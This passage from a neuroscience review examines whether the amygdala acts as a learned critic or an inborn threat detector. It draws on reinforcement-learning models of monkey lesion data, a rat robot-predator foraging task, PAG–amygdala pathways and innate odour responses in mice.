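- On the first trial the juice does not come. The error is −1, but V falls by only 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05, to 0.95, because the cue was getting so little attention. Associability jumps to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
- On the second trial the juice is missing again. The error is −0.95, and V now falls by 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.26, to 0.69. Associability rises to 0.75.
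- On the third trial the juice returns. The error is +0.31, so V rises by 0.12 to 0.81, and associability drops back to 0.53.

The animal learns about five times as much from the second omission as from the first, even though the second is slightly less surprising. With a fixed learning rate, it would have learned most from the first. If the juice had doubled on the first trial instead of being omitted, associability would still have risen to 0.55.

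Roesch, Calu and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Variations in Event Processing during Learning in Basolateral Amygdala*, looked for such a signal in rats by recording from single basolateral cells during a task in which the rewards changed unexpectedly. According to the summary in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, the cells signalled unsigned prediction errors at the time of the reward. The unsigned error is |R − V| in the formula, and it drives associability.

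So the basolateral amygdala contains both salience and value signals. The two are related, since a circuit can register surprise only if it, or something that feeds it, already holds a prediction. Roesch and colleagues' result rules out the idea that every basolateral cell that responds to reward signals how good the reward is. Their review from the same year, *All That Glitters … Dissociating Attention and Outcome Expectancy From Prediction Errors Signals*, cautions that although dopamine cells appear to signal prediction errors, similar activity elsewhere in the brain can reflect attention or expectation.

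The surprise signal also depends on dopamine cells in the midbrain, as Esber, Roesch and colleagues (2012) found in *Attention-related Pearce-Kay-Hall signals in basolateral amygdala require the midbrain dopaminergic system*. Those cells carry signed errors, so the sign must be lost somewhere between them and the amygdala's surprise signal. This is encouraging for the learned view, because it means the brainstem supplies teaching signals for rewards as well as shocks.

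The central amygdala seems to have a different role in learning from surprise. Haney, Calu and colleagues (2010), in *Inactivation of the Central But Not the Basolateral Nucleus of the Amygdala*, used a procedure called overexpectation. An animal learns separately that a tone and a light each predict one pellet. It then gets both cues together with a single pellet. Together the cues predict two pellets, so the error is −1 and both should lose value, even though the reward is the same as before. Inactivating the central part disrupted this learning, but inactivating the basolateral part did not. Calu, Roesch and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of variations in event processing during learning in central nucleus*, note that lesion studies had already linked the central part to attention, particularly when an expected reward fails to appear.

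Attention is still a serious alternative to value as an explanation of basolateral activity. In *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* (February 2026), Wong, Killcross and colleagues tested a theory that the basolateral amygdala processes whatever is at the focus of a rat's attention, while the nearby perirhinal cortex processes what is at the edge.

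### Learning about rewards without an amygdala

Recordings cannot show whether an animal needs the signals, so Costa, Dal Monte and colleagues (2016), in *Amygdala and Ventral Striatum Make Distinct Contributions to Reinforcement Learning*, compared four monkeys with amygdala lesions, three with lesions of the ventral striatum and four with no lesion. The ventral striatum is the lower part of the striatum. In the usual account of reinforcement learning, it is where the brain uses dopamine signals to learn what things are worth.

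The monkeys chose between two new pictures by looking at one of them. In the first experiment, the better picture earned juice on 80% of trials and the worse one on 20%, or the rates were 70% and 30%, or 60% and 40%. Between trials 30 and 50 of each 80-trial block, the two pictures swapped reward rates. In a second experiment, the better picture always earned a reward and the worse one never did.

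Both kinds of lesion reduced the number of correct choices in both experiments, and amygdala lesions reduced it more. Lost motivation does not explain this, because all three groups abandoned similar numbers of trials.

A monkey can choose badly because it has poor estimates of the pictures' values or because good estimates have too little influence on its choices. To separate these, Costa and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. The model has learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded trials, and a parameter β for how consistently the monkey picks the option with the higher value:

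chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

If the two pictures differ in value by 0.5, a monkey with a β of 4 picks the better one 88% of the time. A monkey that has learned the same values but has a β of 2 picks it only 73% of the time.

Amygdala lesions lowered the learning rate and the consistency. The monkeys learned less from rewards whether the outcomes were certain or uncertain. Ventral striatum lesions slowed learning only when outcomes were uncertain. When outcomes were certain, monkeys with these lesions made extra errors because they answered too fast. They did as well as the controls when the researchers compared only trials with matching reaction times.

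We would expect damage to a critic to lower the learning rate. Lower consistency is harder to interpret, because it could come from noisy value estimates or from damage to the link between value and action, which is not part of a critic.

Costa and colleagues also fitted the Pearce–Hall hybrid. They found only weak evidence that either lesion changed associability, and the simpler rule with a fixed learning rate described all the groups with fewer parameters. This does not contradict the recordings in rats, since a task whose outcomes are always partly random is poorly suited to detecting the effect. When a good picture goes unrewarded on one trial in five, a surprise is often due to chance, and extra attention to it may not help.

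The larger difficulty is that similar lesions have often had no such effect. Early experimenters removed the amygdala by suction or destroyed it with radio-frequency heating, and their monkeys became very poor at reversals. In *Selective Bilateral Amygdala Lesions in Rhesus Monkeys Fail to Disrupt Object Reversal*, Izquierdo and Murray (2007) used a toxin that kills cells but largely spares fibres passing through the amygdala, and found no impairment. Costa and colleagues cite later experiments in which monkeys with amygdala lesions did better than controls on the first few reversals.

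The type of lesion cannot explain the conflict, because Costa and colleagues also used a toxin. Differences in training might explain it. Izquierdo and Murray's monkeys worked mainly or only with objects that always or never brought a reward, whereas Costa's monkeys had already spent weeks with uncertain rewards and saw new pictures every 80 trials. Costa and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the impairment was so large and general.

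Brain imaging also suggests that the amygdala is less helpful for learning from rewards. Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*, scanned macaques doing reversal tasks. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether a monkey would repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one. In a second experiment, with uncertain rewards, the amygdala's signal reflected rewards that were irrelevant to the choice.

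The amygdala may matter less for remembering which objects came with a reward than for estimating what that reward is worth now. Kazama and Bachevalier (2013), in *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning*, made amygdala lesions in five monkeys one or two weeks after birth and tested them at four and six years old, alongside four controls. The lesioned monkeys learned normally which objects came with food. But when one of the foods lost its appeal, they were much worse than the controls at switching away from the objects paired with it.

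This result fits Wassum's point that habit can hide the loss of a value estimate. The simplest critic, trained only by temporal-difference errors, could not produce it. Such a critic stores a number for each object, and when the animal is full, that number falls only after the animal has chosen the object again and found the food disappointing. To switch at once, the brain must connect the object to a particular food and that food to the current state of the body.

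### Learning about pictures or about sides

A monkey that looks at a red square on the left and gets juice could attribute the reward to the red square or to looking left. In *Effects of Amygdala Lesions on Object-Based Versus Action-Based Learning in Macaques*, Taswell, Costa and colleagues (2020) tested whether the amygdala has a special role in learning which object brings reward. They mixed blocks in which one picture brought more reward with blocks in which one side of the screen did, and did not signal to the monkeys which type of block they were in.

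The lesioned monkeys did worse in both tasks. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data together with the uncertain-reward data from the 2016 experiment and data from monkeys with ventral striatum lesions on the mixed task. Each task had four monkeys with amygdala lesions, and the same three monkeys with ventral striatum lesions did both. The table shows the difference between lesioned monkeys and controls in how often they chose the better option.

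| What predicted reward | Amygdala lesions | Ventral striatum lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, in a task where only pictures ever mattered | −17.2 points | −9.6 points |
| Pictures, in the mixed task | −10.5 points | −20.9 points |
| Sides, in the mixed task | −7.0 points | −3.7 points (not significant) |

The ventral striatum column makes sense if that region helps monkeys learn about pictures but contributes little to learning about sides. The amygdala column is harder to explain. Amygdala lesions impaired picture learning more than ventral striatum lesions did in the first task, but less in the mixed task. A simple ranking of how much each region contributes to picture learning cannot account for both results.

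Woo and colleagues propose that monkeys learn about pictures and sides at the same time, and that the amygdala affects how much weight each kind of learning gets. Their model has two learners, which it combines as follows:

value of an option = ω × V(picture) + (1 − ω) × V(side)

If the picture on the left has a value of 0.8, the left side has a value of 0.4 and ω is 0.5, the option is worth 0.6. After each trial, ω moves toward whichever learner gave the chosen option the higher value, here the picture learner. The authors call this arbitration. In the best-fitting version, a second parameter, ρ, which is fixed for each monkey, sets the underlying strength of the picture values relative to the side values.

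This version described the choices of all three groups better than models with one learner or a fixed ω. Woo and colleagues also tried a rule that moves ω toward the learner with the smaller prediction error, regardless of sign, but it fit the monkeys' choices less well. They suggest that arbitration depends more on signed errors than on the unsigned errors that Roesch and colleagues recorded.

Ventral striatum lesions lowered ρ, which weakened the picture values throughout. Amygdala lesions left ρ about the same but lowered ω at the start of a block. In the mixed task, this starting ω averaged 0.37 in controls and 0.18 after amygdala lesions, so the lesioned monkeys began each block relying heavily on sides. In controls, ω then moved faster toward the correct learner than away from it. After amygdala lesions, the two rates did not differ significantly in either kind of block.

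Another result depends less on the details of the model. Over many sessions of the task where only pictures mattered, monkeys with ventral striatum lesions gradually relied more on pictures, but monkeys with amygdala lesions did not. An intact amygdala seems to have helped the first group compensate.

The proposal might also explain why amygdala lesions sometimes improve performance. In some simulations, a monkey that learned much more from rewards than from omissions kept choosing a picture that was no longer rewarded. A low starting ω helped because the side learner kept making the monkey try the other picture. Woo and colleagues suggest that long training before a reversal, as in many earlier experiments, puts monkeys in this situation.

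This explanation is attractive, but there are reasons for caution. When ρ is included, the two lesion groups start the mixed blocks with similar overall weightings of pictures and sides, so the claim that one lesion affects arbitration and the other affects the strength of picture values depends on how the model divides that weighting between ω and ρ. The groups were also small, and the lesions did not distinguish between parts of the amygdala. Monkeys without an amygdala still arbitrated, so Woo and colleagues conclude only that the amygdala helps to set the balance. Woo's doctoral thesis (2026) reports single cells that represent the arbitration weight, but its argument for the amygdala's role still relies on the lesions.

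The press coverage goes further than the paper. In Dartmouth's *The Brain's Primitive 'Fear Center' Is Actually a Sophisticated Mediator*, Alireza Soltani, the senior author, suggests that the findings could help people overcome a fear of spiders. The monkeys were working for juice, and the worst outcome was getting none. Soltani also says that a healthy amygdala promotes exploration, whereas in the simulations of improved reversal, the low starting weight typical of lesioned monkeys makes an animal explore more.

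### How well the word "critic" fits

The lesion experiments reasonably support the claim that the amygdala contributes to learning from reward, at least when monkeys must keep learning about new pictures. Kazama and Bachevalier's results indicate that it also helps monkeys adjust their choices to a food's current value. Both functions are critic-like, and the evidence for both is causal. The signed value signals that Paton and colleagues found track the monkeys' learning closely, but the experiment did not remove them to see whether the learning suffered.

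*Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques before and after amygdala lesions. Many cells there normally signal how large a reward the monkey can expect. The lesions significantly weakened this signal but did not abolish it, and they had no such effect in the medial prefrontal cortex. So the amygdala supplies or helps to maintain part of the orbitofrontal value signal, and the rest comes from elsewhere.

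People also have overlapping value signals. In the brain-imaging study *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, volunteers learned from experience which stimulus predicted an unpleasant outcome. As they came to expect that outcome more strongly, activity rose in the amygdala and striatum and fell in part of the frontal cortex. When the experimenters told other volunteers about the outcomes, the instructions changed learning in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex but not in the amygdala. The amygdala may therefore be a critic that has to learn from experience, alongside other critics that can also use instructions.

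"Critic" is too narrow in one respect. A critic does not select actions, but *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* reports that amygdala cells encode choices as well as value. As a monkey looked from one object to another, the cells' activity shifted from signaling the value of each object to signaling whether the monkey would choose the one it was looking at. This is again a correlation, and the cells might reflect a decision made elsewhere.

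The word "value" may also be too strong. Most of these experiments, like fear conditioning, could not distinguish a critic from a circuit that predicts only the next outcome, because each of Paton's images came one step before the liquid or the puff, and in the choice tasks the juice arrived at the end of the same trial. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* reviews recordings that link amygdala cells to planning for later rewards.

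## The robot predator: amygdala responses to an unlearned threat

The experiments described so far used tones and pictures that meant nothing to the animals until researchers paired them with a shock, a puff of air or juice. An inborn threat detector would not be expected to respond to them before that pairing.

Choi and Kim (2010), in *Amygdala regulates risk of predation in rats foraging in a dynamic fear environment*, used LEGO to build a robot that rats feared without any such pairing.

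### A hungry rat and a snapping robot

University of Washington's *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010) describes an experiment with rats that had been short of food for several days and had learned to leave a nest, fetch a pellet and return. The rats then met an alligator-shaped robot about twice their size. Whenever a rat came near the food, the robot lurched forward about 23 cm, snapped its jaws and withdrew. The researchers had never paired the robot with pain.

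The rats ran back to the nest and froze for a moment. They were hungry, so they slowly came out again. Most learned that they could safely take a pellet placed about 25 cm from the nest, out of the robot's path. None got the pellet at about 76 cm. So the task combines an unlearned reaction with learning that starts almost at once.

Choi and Kim then lowered and raised activity in the amygdala. Rats with amygdala lesions ran straight for the food and barely flinched when the robot lunged. Muscimol, a drug that imitates the inhibitory transmitter GABA, had the same effect on rats with intact brains. Rats given bicuculline, which increases neural activity, would not come out even for a pellet at a safe distance.

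The amygdala clearly affects how much risk a hungry rat will take. Kim goes further in the university's account, saying, "Through our amygdala, we instinctively know what keeps us safe." The experiment does not show that this instinctive knowledge is in the amygdala. Disabling the amygdala could make a rat less cautious even if another region detects the threat and the amygdala only relays the signal, just as cutting the wire between a smoke detector and its bell silences the alarm.

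Kim, Kim and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Amygdaloid And Non-amygdaloid Fear Both Influence Avoidance Of Risky Foraging In Hungry Rats* that avoidance in this kind of task depends partly on fear signals from the amygdala and partly on fear that arises elsewhere.

### Two ways to explain the flight

On the inborn-detector view, signals about the approaching robot reach the amygdala, where cells detect the danger, and the amygdala makes the rat flee. Alternatively, a brainstem circuit may detect the robot and send a signal to the amygdala, which then changes the rat's behaviour and learns from the outcome.

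Both explanations predict that a rat will flee at the first encounter and that its amygdala cells will respond. To decide between them, researchers have to disable one region and see what the other can still do. The table below lists the predictions. Its inborn-detector view follows the textbook order, in which the amygdala acts through the PAG.

| Experiment | If the amygdala detects the robot | If the brainstem detects it and alerts the amygdala |
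|---|---|---|
| Disable the amygdala, then launch the robot | The rat does not flee | The rat does not flee, or flees less |
| Disable the amygdala, then stimulate the dorsal PAG | The rat flees, because the PAG is the output station | The rat does not flee, because the alarm cannot get past the amygdala |
| Disable the PAG, then stimulate the amygdala | The rat does not flee | The rat flees |
| Silence the dorsal PAG, then launch the robot and record from the amygdala | Amygdala cells respond as usual | Amygdala cells respond weakly or not at all |

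Choi and Kim did the first of these experiments, and its result fits both explanations.

### Flight without a robot

Kim, Horovitz and colleagues (2013), in *Dorsal periaqueductal gray-amygdala pathway conveys both innate and learned fear responses in rats*, noted that the evidence for the textbook order of the amygdala and the PAG was inconsistent. They electrically stimulated either the dorsal PAG or the basolateral amygdala while rats foraged with no robot present. Stimulating either region made the rats run back to the nest.

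Stimulating the dorsal PAG produced flight only if the amygdala was intact, whereas stimulating the amygdala produced flight even without an intact PAG. This is the pattern in the right-hand column, and it suggests that, for this kind of flight, the alarm signal travels up from the PAG to the amygdala and leaves by another route.

The finding is compatible with the standard account of freezing, which concerns the ventrolateral PAG. The dorsal and ventrolateral columns can be at opposite positions in the circuit, just as they had different effects on fear learning.

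The result also doesn't fully support the learned view. If the amygdala's signals are useless at birth, it is odd that inexperienced rats need it to flee when the PAG is stimulated. Running home may be partly learned. In a small chamber, the same stimulation produced a burst of activity instead of an escape to a particular place. The foraging rats had practised leaving the nest and returning to it for days, so the amygdala could have been contributing something they had learned, such as that the nest was safe. The other possibility is that an inborn pathway for flight passes through the amygdala, which would then have an inborn output without an inborn trigger. The stimulation experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

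A defender of the inborn-detector view could reply that the amygdala might detect the robot by itself and also receive alarms from the PAG. The 2013 results would then be correct about the route from the PAG but give little evidence about where the rat's brain first detects the robot. Only the experiment in the last row of the table tests that directly.

Reports from people fit the idea that an alarm can start in the PAG. According to the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, some patients with intractable pain felt intense fear and panic when surgeons stimulated their dorsal PAG, and one felt that somebody was chasing him. Kim and colleagues suggest that such feelings come from a signal from the PAG to the amygdala, but the surgeons did not test whether the feelings require the amygdala.

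### Cells that respond to the robot

The 2024 study used light instead of electrical stimulation, which can also excite passing fibres and more distant cells. Two seconds of flashing light made nine rats with a light-sensitive protein in the dorsal PAG abandon the food and flee to the nest, even when the pellet was only 25 cm from the nest. Four control rats, whose cells did not respond to light, kept foraging.

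Kim and colleagues also recorded from the dorsal PAG while rats faced a robot that surged at about 75 cm per second. Of 94 cells in five rats, 22 began to fire more within half a second of the robot's launch, but not in the sessions before and after, when there was no robot. For 20 of those 22 cells, firing did not correlate significantly with the rat's speed, so most of the responses were not simply a by-product of running.

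In another six rats, the group recorded from the basolateral amygdala while stimulating the dorsal PAG with light. Of 320 amygdala cells, 34 fired more in response. Three of these rats were then exposed to the robot, so the researchers could compare its effects with those of the light on the same 85 cells. The robot excited about a quarter of them, and it was more likely to excite a cell that had responded to PAG stimulation than one that had not.

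Cells that fired strongly to the light also tended to fire strongly to the robot. The correlation was 0.41, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation, although Kim and colleagues describe the two responses as highly correlated. In 26 pairs of cells, the two cells fired in close succession after the robot surged. Sixteen of these pairs included at least one cell that had responded to PAG stimulation, and only this group was more coordinated with the robot than in the other sessions.

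The PAG can therefore drive some of the amygdala cells that respond to an approaching robot, but it is less certain that it does so when the robot approaches. The PAG and amygdala recordings came from different rats, so the half-second window cannot show which region responded first. The robot could also have stopped before the window ended, because a 23 cm surge at that speed takes only about 0.3 seconds.

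The order of the sessions is another weakness. The rats received 320 pulses of light earlier on the same day they met the robot, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this stimulation might have made the amygdala more sensitive to predators. If so, it could have created some of the overlap between the two sets of responses.

The bigger problem for the test of an unlearned threat is that most recordings did not come from first encounters. The PAG study covered 42 recording days in five rats, and the comparison of light and robot covered 16 days in three rats. At most five of the 42 days, and three of the 16, could have been a rat's first meeting with the robot. By the later days, the amygdala could have learned to recognise it. Rats flee the robot the first time they meet it, without training, but these recordings do not show that the amygdala's response is also unlearned.

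### The route through the thalamus

Kim and colleagues also looked for the relay between the PAG and the amygdala. They traced fibres from the dorsal PAG to the midline thalamus, then measured c-Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells. Ten rats that had encountered the robot had more c-Fos in the paraventricular nucleus than six that had only foraged, but the other midline nuclei showed no difference. In some of the rats, the researchers had also labelled the cells that send fibres to the amygdala, and a larger share of these cells was active after encountering the robot.

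Yeh and colleagues found that the paraventricular nucleus is also a likely relay for the signal that teaches rats to fear a tone. The same route might therefore carry both alarms about predators and teaching signals about shocks. But activity in a plausible relay does not show that the signal passes through it. A reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that no experiment had blocked the pathway, and Kim and colleagues replied that a proper test would require a separate study.

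The amygdala may have other sources of information about the robot. *Subcortico-amygdala pathway processes innate and learned threats* (Khalil, Faress and colleagues, 2023) describes a route from the thalamus to the amygdala in mice. If such a route can carry threat signals to the amygdala without the PAG, silencing the PAG might leave the amygdala's response to the robot intact.

Even then, the amygdala would not necessarily be the detector. Kim and colleagues propose that detection begins in visual pathways such as the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, but they did not record from it. The hypothalamus may also contribute. Wang, Schuette and colleagues found that a pathway from the hypothalamus to the PAG affects how vigorously mice escape (*Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor from innate and conditioned threats*,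 2021).

The brainstem explanation has more support, mainly because of the 2013 stimulation experiments. There is good evidence that the PAG can alert the amygdala, but none yet that the amygdala needs this alert to respond to a real surge.

### Changing the choice and learning from the attack

If the amygdala's main job here is to change behaviour, its effects should extend beyond fleeing. The bicuculline result fits this, since the drug gave the rats no new information about the robot but made them give up a safe meal. *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics* describes a later version of the task, in which rats could choose between a chocolate pellet and a standard one. They reliably preferred the chocolate until approaching it made the robot surge, then shifted toward the standard pellet. The threat had changed which food was worth pursuing,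 and the researchers link this change to activity in the amygdala and frontal cortex.

*When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision*, a critique of research on fear, argues that recordings from part of the basolateral amygdala do not fit the simple account that amygdala cells signal the threat and generate the defence. The 2024 study did find cells that respond to the robot, so the dispute is over what the population as a whole does. An amygdala that weighs food against danger would not need to be most active whenever danger is greatest.

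The evidence that the amygdala learns from the robot is weaker. In *‘Fearful-place’ coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, four rats took an average of 2.7 seconds to reach the food before the robot appeared and 5.5 seconds while it was attacking. They got the pellet on only 3.6% of the trials with an attack. Once the robot was gone, they took 3.0 seconds, so whatever they had learned did not make them much more hesitant in the arena.

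A robot can still act as a training signal in other settings. *Conditioned flight response in female rats to naturalistic threat is estrous-cycle dependent* paired a tone with a chasing robot, instead of a shock, on a circular track. The flight response that female rats learned depended on the stage of their reproductive cycle. By contrast, Kim and colleagues note that rats in naturalistic settings do not readily acquire conditioned fear from either a shock or a predator. They also do not know whether the same PAG cells respond to predators and to pain. If the same cells respond to both, a robot attack could train the amygdala much as a shock does, but if the cells are separate, shock experiments may be a poor guide to how rats learn about predators.

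### Panic without an amygdala

Some alarm reactions do not need the amygdala. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), one deep breath left them gasping and trying to tear off their masks, and they later described the panic as completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had not expected them to panic, because his work on mice had shown that the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide directly. The review *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that basolateral amygdala cells are about ten times less sensitive to the gas than the main sensor in the brainstem.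 *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that an intact amygdala might even restrain panic. Three patients are too few to settle that, but they do show that a human brain can produce panic without a working amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues distinguish this internal threat from external ones, so the result does not show that a person or a rat could recognise an attacking robot without the amygdala.

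### Predators and fast-moving objects

One objection is that the experiments reveal nothing about inborn knowledge of predators, because a LEGO alligator does not look much like any animal that hunts rats. The rats may have been reacting to a large object moving quickly toward them, and a toy car might have had the same effect.

The objection is right that the robot results don't require a rat to have inborn knowledge as specific as a picture of a predator. Kim and colleagues cite the suggestion that approach is a simple and reliable danger signal, because genes cannot encode a description of every possible predator but all predators have to get close to their prey. Dorsal PAG cells did not become more active when the robot stood still. In the experiment where female rats learned to flee from a tone, the robot was a box on four rubber tyres.

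But an inborn trigger can be broad. A mouse's flight from an expanding shadow is inborn even if a falling hat would also set it off. A simple cue also makes the brainstem explanation more plausible, because a midbrain visual circuit could respond to size and movement without identifying the animal.

It is harder to tell how much of the reaction is unlearned. Laboratory rats have never met an alligator, but people have reached toward them with large hands since they were young. The rats might have learned to be wary of anything that approaches fast, including the robot. The 2024 study varied how far the robot surged, but not its speed, so it cannot show which feature of the movement mattered. A much better test would be to raise rats without experience of large approaching objects, then compare their responses to a robot that charges and one that retreats at the same speed.

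Other experiments suggest that rodents recognise more than movement. Kim and colleagues cite work in which the dorsal PAG of mice became more active near an anaesthetised rat, which was as motionless as the parked robot. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* reports that mice defend themselves less against a dummy rat than against a live anaesthetised one, which differs from the dummy in smell as well as appearance. Watson, Cerminara and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Fear in the Periaqueductal Gray*, placed filter paper carrying cat odour in rats' home cages and found that 14 of 23 dorsal PAG cells fired more in the first 20 seconds. The response was weaker in the ventral PAG. These rats had some experience of danger, because they had received shocks two days earlier, but the shocks had come with a tone and not with cat odour. Odours are therefore better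 candidates than the robot for inborn triggers that identify a particular kind of animal.

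## Odours and mates: amygdala cells with inborn roles

Mice avoid trimethylthiazoline (TMT), a chemical in fox secretions, without any training. TMT is a better test of inborn triggers than a charging robot, because a laboratory-bred mouse has had no chance to learn about foxes and the route from its nose to its amygdala is short. The review *The smell of fear* traces this route through two synapses, one in the olfactory bulb and one at the front of the cortical amygdala. An alarm from the PAG, in the brainstem, could explain why amygdala cells respond to the robot, but the route from the nose does not pass through the brainstem.

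### From the nose to the cortical amygdala

Each smell-sensing cell in a mouse's nose carries one type of receptor. Cells with the same receptor are scattered across a zone of the nasal lining, but their fibres converge on two small clusters in the olfactory bulb, called glomeruli, which are in the same place in every mouse. Root, Denny and colleagues (2014) explain in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior* that each glomerulus sends fibres to a broad but predictable patch of the cortical amygdala, while its fibres to the piriform cortex, another smell region, spread out with no apparent order.

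Genes could attach a reaction to a particular odour only if that odour's signals arrive somewhere predictable, as they do in the cortical amygdala but not in the piriform cortex. Root and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers artificially activated arbitrary groups of piriform cells. The animals reacted only after they had learned to associate the activation with something good or bad, as we would expect if the piriform cortex learns from scratch.

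To measure unlearned reactions, Root and colleagues put mice in an arena with four quarters and blew an odour into one of them. They scored each mouse as follows:

score = (percentage of time in the odour quarter − 25) / 0.25

A mouse that ignores the odour spends 25% of its time near it and scores 0, while one that never goes near it scores −100. TMT scored −83, so the mice spent about 4% of their time near it. A chemical from rose oil, 2-phenylethanol, scored +49, which means they spent about 37% of their time near it. Most odours scored close to zero.

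The group then gave cells in the bulb a protein that silences them under yellow light, and placed optical fibres above the cortical amygdala. Light from the fibres silenced the bulb's input to the cortical amygdala but not its other outputs. In other mice, the group silenced the whole upper bulb or the cells of the cortical amygdala.

| What the light silenced | Odour | Score without light | Score with light | Mice |
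|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of the olfactory bulb | TMT | −82 | −18 | 3 |
| Bulb fibres in the cortical amygdala | TMT | −65 | −8 | 11 |
| Cells of the cortical amygdala | TMT | −70 | −15 | 5 |
| Bulb fibres in the cortical amygdala | Rose chemical | +48 | −8 | 6 |

Both reactions came back when the researchers stopped silencing the fibres. Light aimed at the bulb's fibres in the piriform cortex or the olfactory tubercle, another smell region, did not disrupt avoidance of TMT. Root and colleagues warn that those two areas are large and the light may not have reached enough of them.

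The light reduced avoidance in all eleven mice, including the half that had it on the first time they were tested with the odour. This counts against a possible defence of the learned view, that another region recognises TMT and quickly trains the amygdala. If that were so, silencing the amygdala at the first test should make little difference, since it would have nothing useful to contribute yet.

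### Replacing an odour with light

Silencing shows that the cortical amygdala is necessary, but it might only relay every smell to a detector elsewhere. Root and colleagues therefore tried to produce the reactions without any odour. In the mice they used, a drug opens a window of time during which any sufficiently active cell in the cortical amygdala permanently acquires a protein that makes it fire under blue light. The mice smelled one odour during this window, and three weeks later the light came on whenever they entered one quarter of an odourless arena.

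Mice with cells labelled by TMT avoided that quarter (−49) and froze more, while mice with cells labelled by the rose chemical were attracted to it (+42). Activating cells labelled by a neutral, fruity odour had no effect, so activating the region does not by itself frighten or attract a mouse. The labelling was reasonably specific. About 80% of the cells labelled by TMT responded when the mouse smelled it again, but only 4% of those labelled by the rose chemical responded to TMT.

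So the signals for TMT and the smell of roses are already separate when they leave the cortical amygdala. There are problems with the simplest explanation, which is that each odour has its own line of cells from the nose to a particular action.

Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, recorded the activity of 345 cells in the same part of the cortical amygdala while 13 mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. Most cells did not respond reliably to any odour. About a third responded to one, and a tenth responded to two. The researchers then trained a computer program to identify the odour from the activity of many cells together. It did well, but it was no more likely to confuse the two aversive odours than to confuse an aversive odour with an attractive one. As a group, the cells seemed to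 encode which odour was present rather than whether it was good or bad.

Stimulating the cells gave a much clearer pattern. Light at the front of the region repelled mice and light at the back attracted them, with a gradual change in between. Howe and colleagues then labelled only cells that had responded to TMT, probably a few hundred in each mouse. Activating the labelled cells at the front repelled the mice, as expected, but activating those at the back attracted them, even though TMT is an aversive odour.

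A cell's effect on behaviour therefore depends more on where it is than on which odour excites it. The front and back also differ in the genes they use and in their connections. Among cells that use glutamate, 88% at the front and almost none at the back use one version of a gene for packaging it, while 97% at the back use another. The front cells send more of their fibres to the medial amygdala, and the back cells send more to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The mice had no training that could have taught the two ends to have opposite effects, which is strong evidence that the outputs are inborn.

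The evidence for an inborn trigger is less complete. Mice avoid TMT without learning, and they need the cortical amygdala to do it, but nobody has found how the odour activates mainly the front cells. Root and colleagues found that aversive odours labelled cells throughout the region, while attractive ones labelled mainly the back. Howe and colleagues saw no such difference. They suggest that gene labelling may detect only strong activity and is too slow to follow brief responses. Their own recordings are also limited, because the mice had their heads fixed and showed no sign of liking or disliking the odours, and many cells responded on fewer than half of the trials.

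Part of the recognition probably happens before the amygdala. The review *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes mice that lacked the upper part of the olfactory bulb and had no inborn fear of TMT. They still learned to fear it when researchers paired it with an injection that made them ill, which shows they could smell it. Inborn and learned fear of the same chemical can evidently start from different parts of the bulb. This evidence suggests that the inborn trigger is a pathway that begins with particular receptors and includes the cortical amygdala, so we shouldn't expect to find a "fox cell" at any one point along it.

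Mice can also learn to act against an inborn odour preference. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) offered thirsty mice water at two ports, one with an attractive odour and one with an aversive odour. The mice preferred the attractive port until the researchers made water less likely there, then switched to the aversive one. As the title indicates, this learning depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, which is outside the amygdala.

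### Basolateral cells that serve inborn and learned reactions

Root and colleagues suggest that learned reactions to odours might use the same output cells as inborn ones. Signals from the olfactory bulb would reach those cells directly for an odour like TMT, and through the piriform cortex for an odour the animal has learned about. They did not test this, but Gore, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Representations of Unconditioned Stimuli in Basolateral Amygdala Mediate Innate and Learned Responses*, tested a similar idea in the basolateral amygdala.

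Gore and colleagues labelled basolateral amygdala cells that responded to stimuli that are rewarding or aversive without training, then reactivated those cells. They also found that after an animal has learned that a neutral cue predicts such a stimulus, its reaction to the cue requires activity in the same cells. They conclude that both the cue and the stimulus ultimately act through these cells.

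This agrees with Zhang and Li's recordings and with the usual account of fear conditioning, in which the tone comes to excite cells that the shock already excites. The brain would not need to build a second route from the tone to freezing.

If the amygdala learns from a teaching signal such as a shock, some of its cells must respond to that signal before any learning. The learned-critic view therefore predicts cells that respond to a shock without training, so finding them doesn't prove that the amygdala has an inborn detector. An untrained response to something that only predicts harm, such as the smell of a fox, would be evidence against the view.

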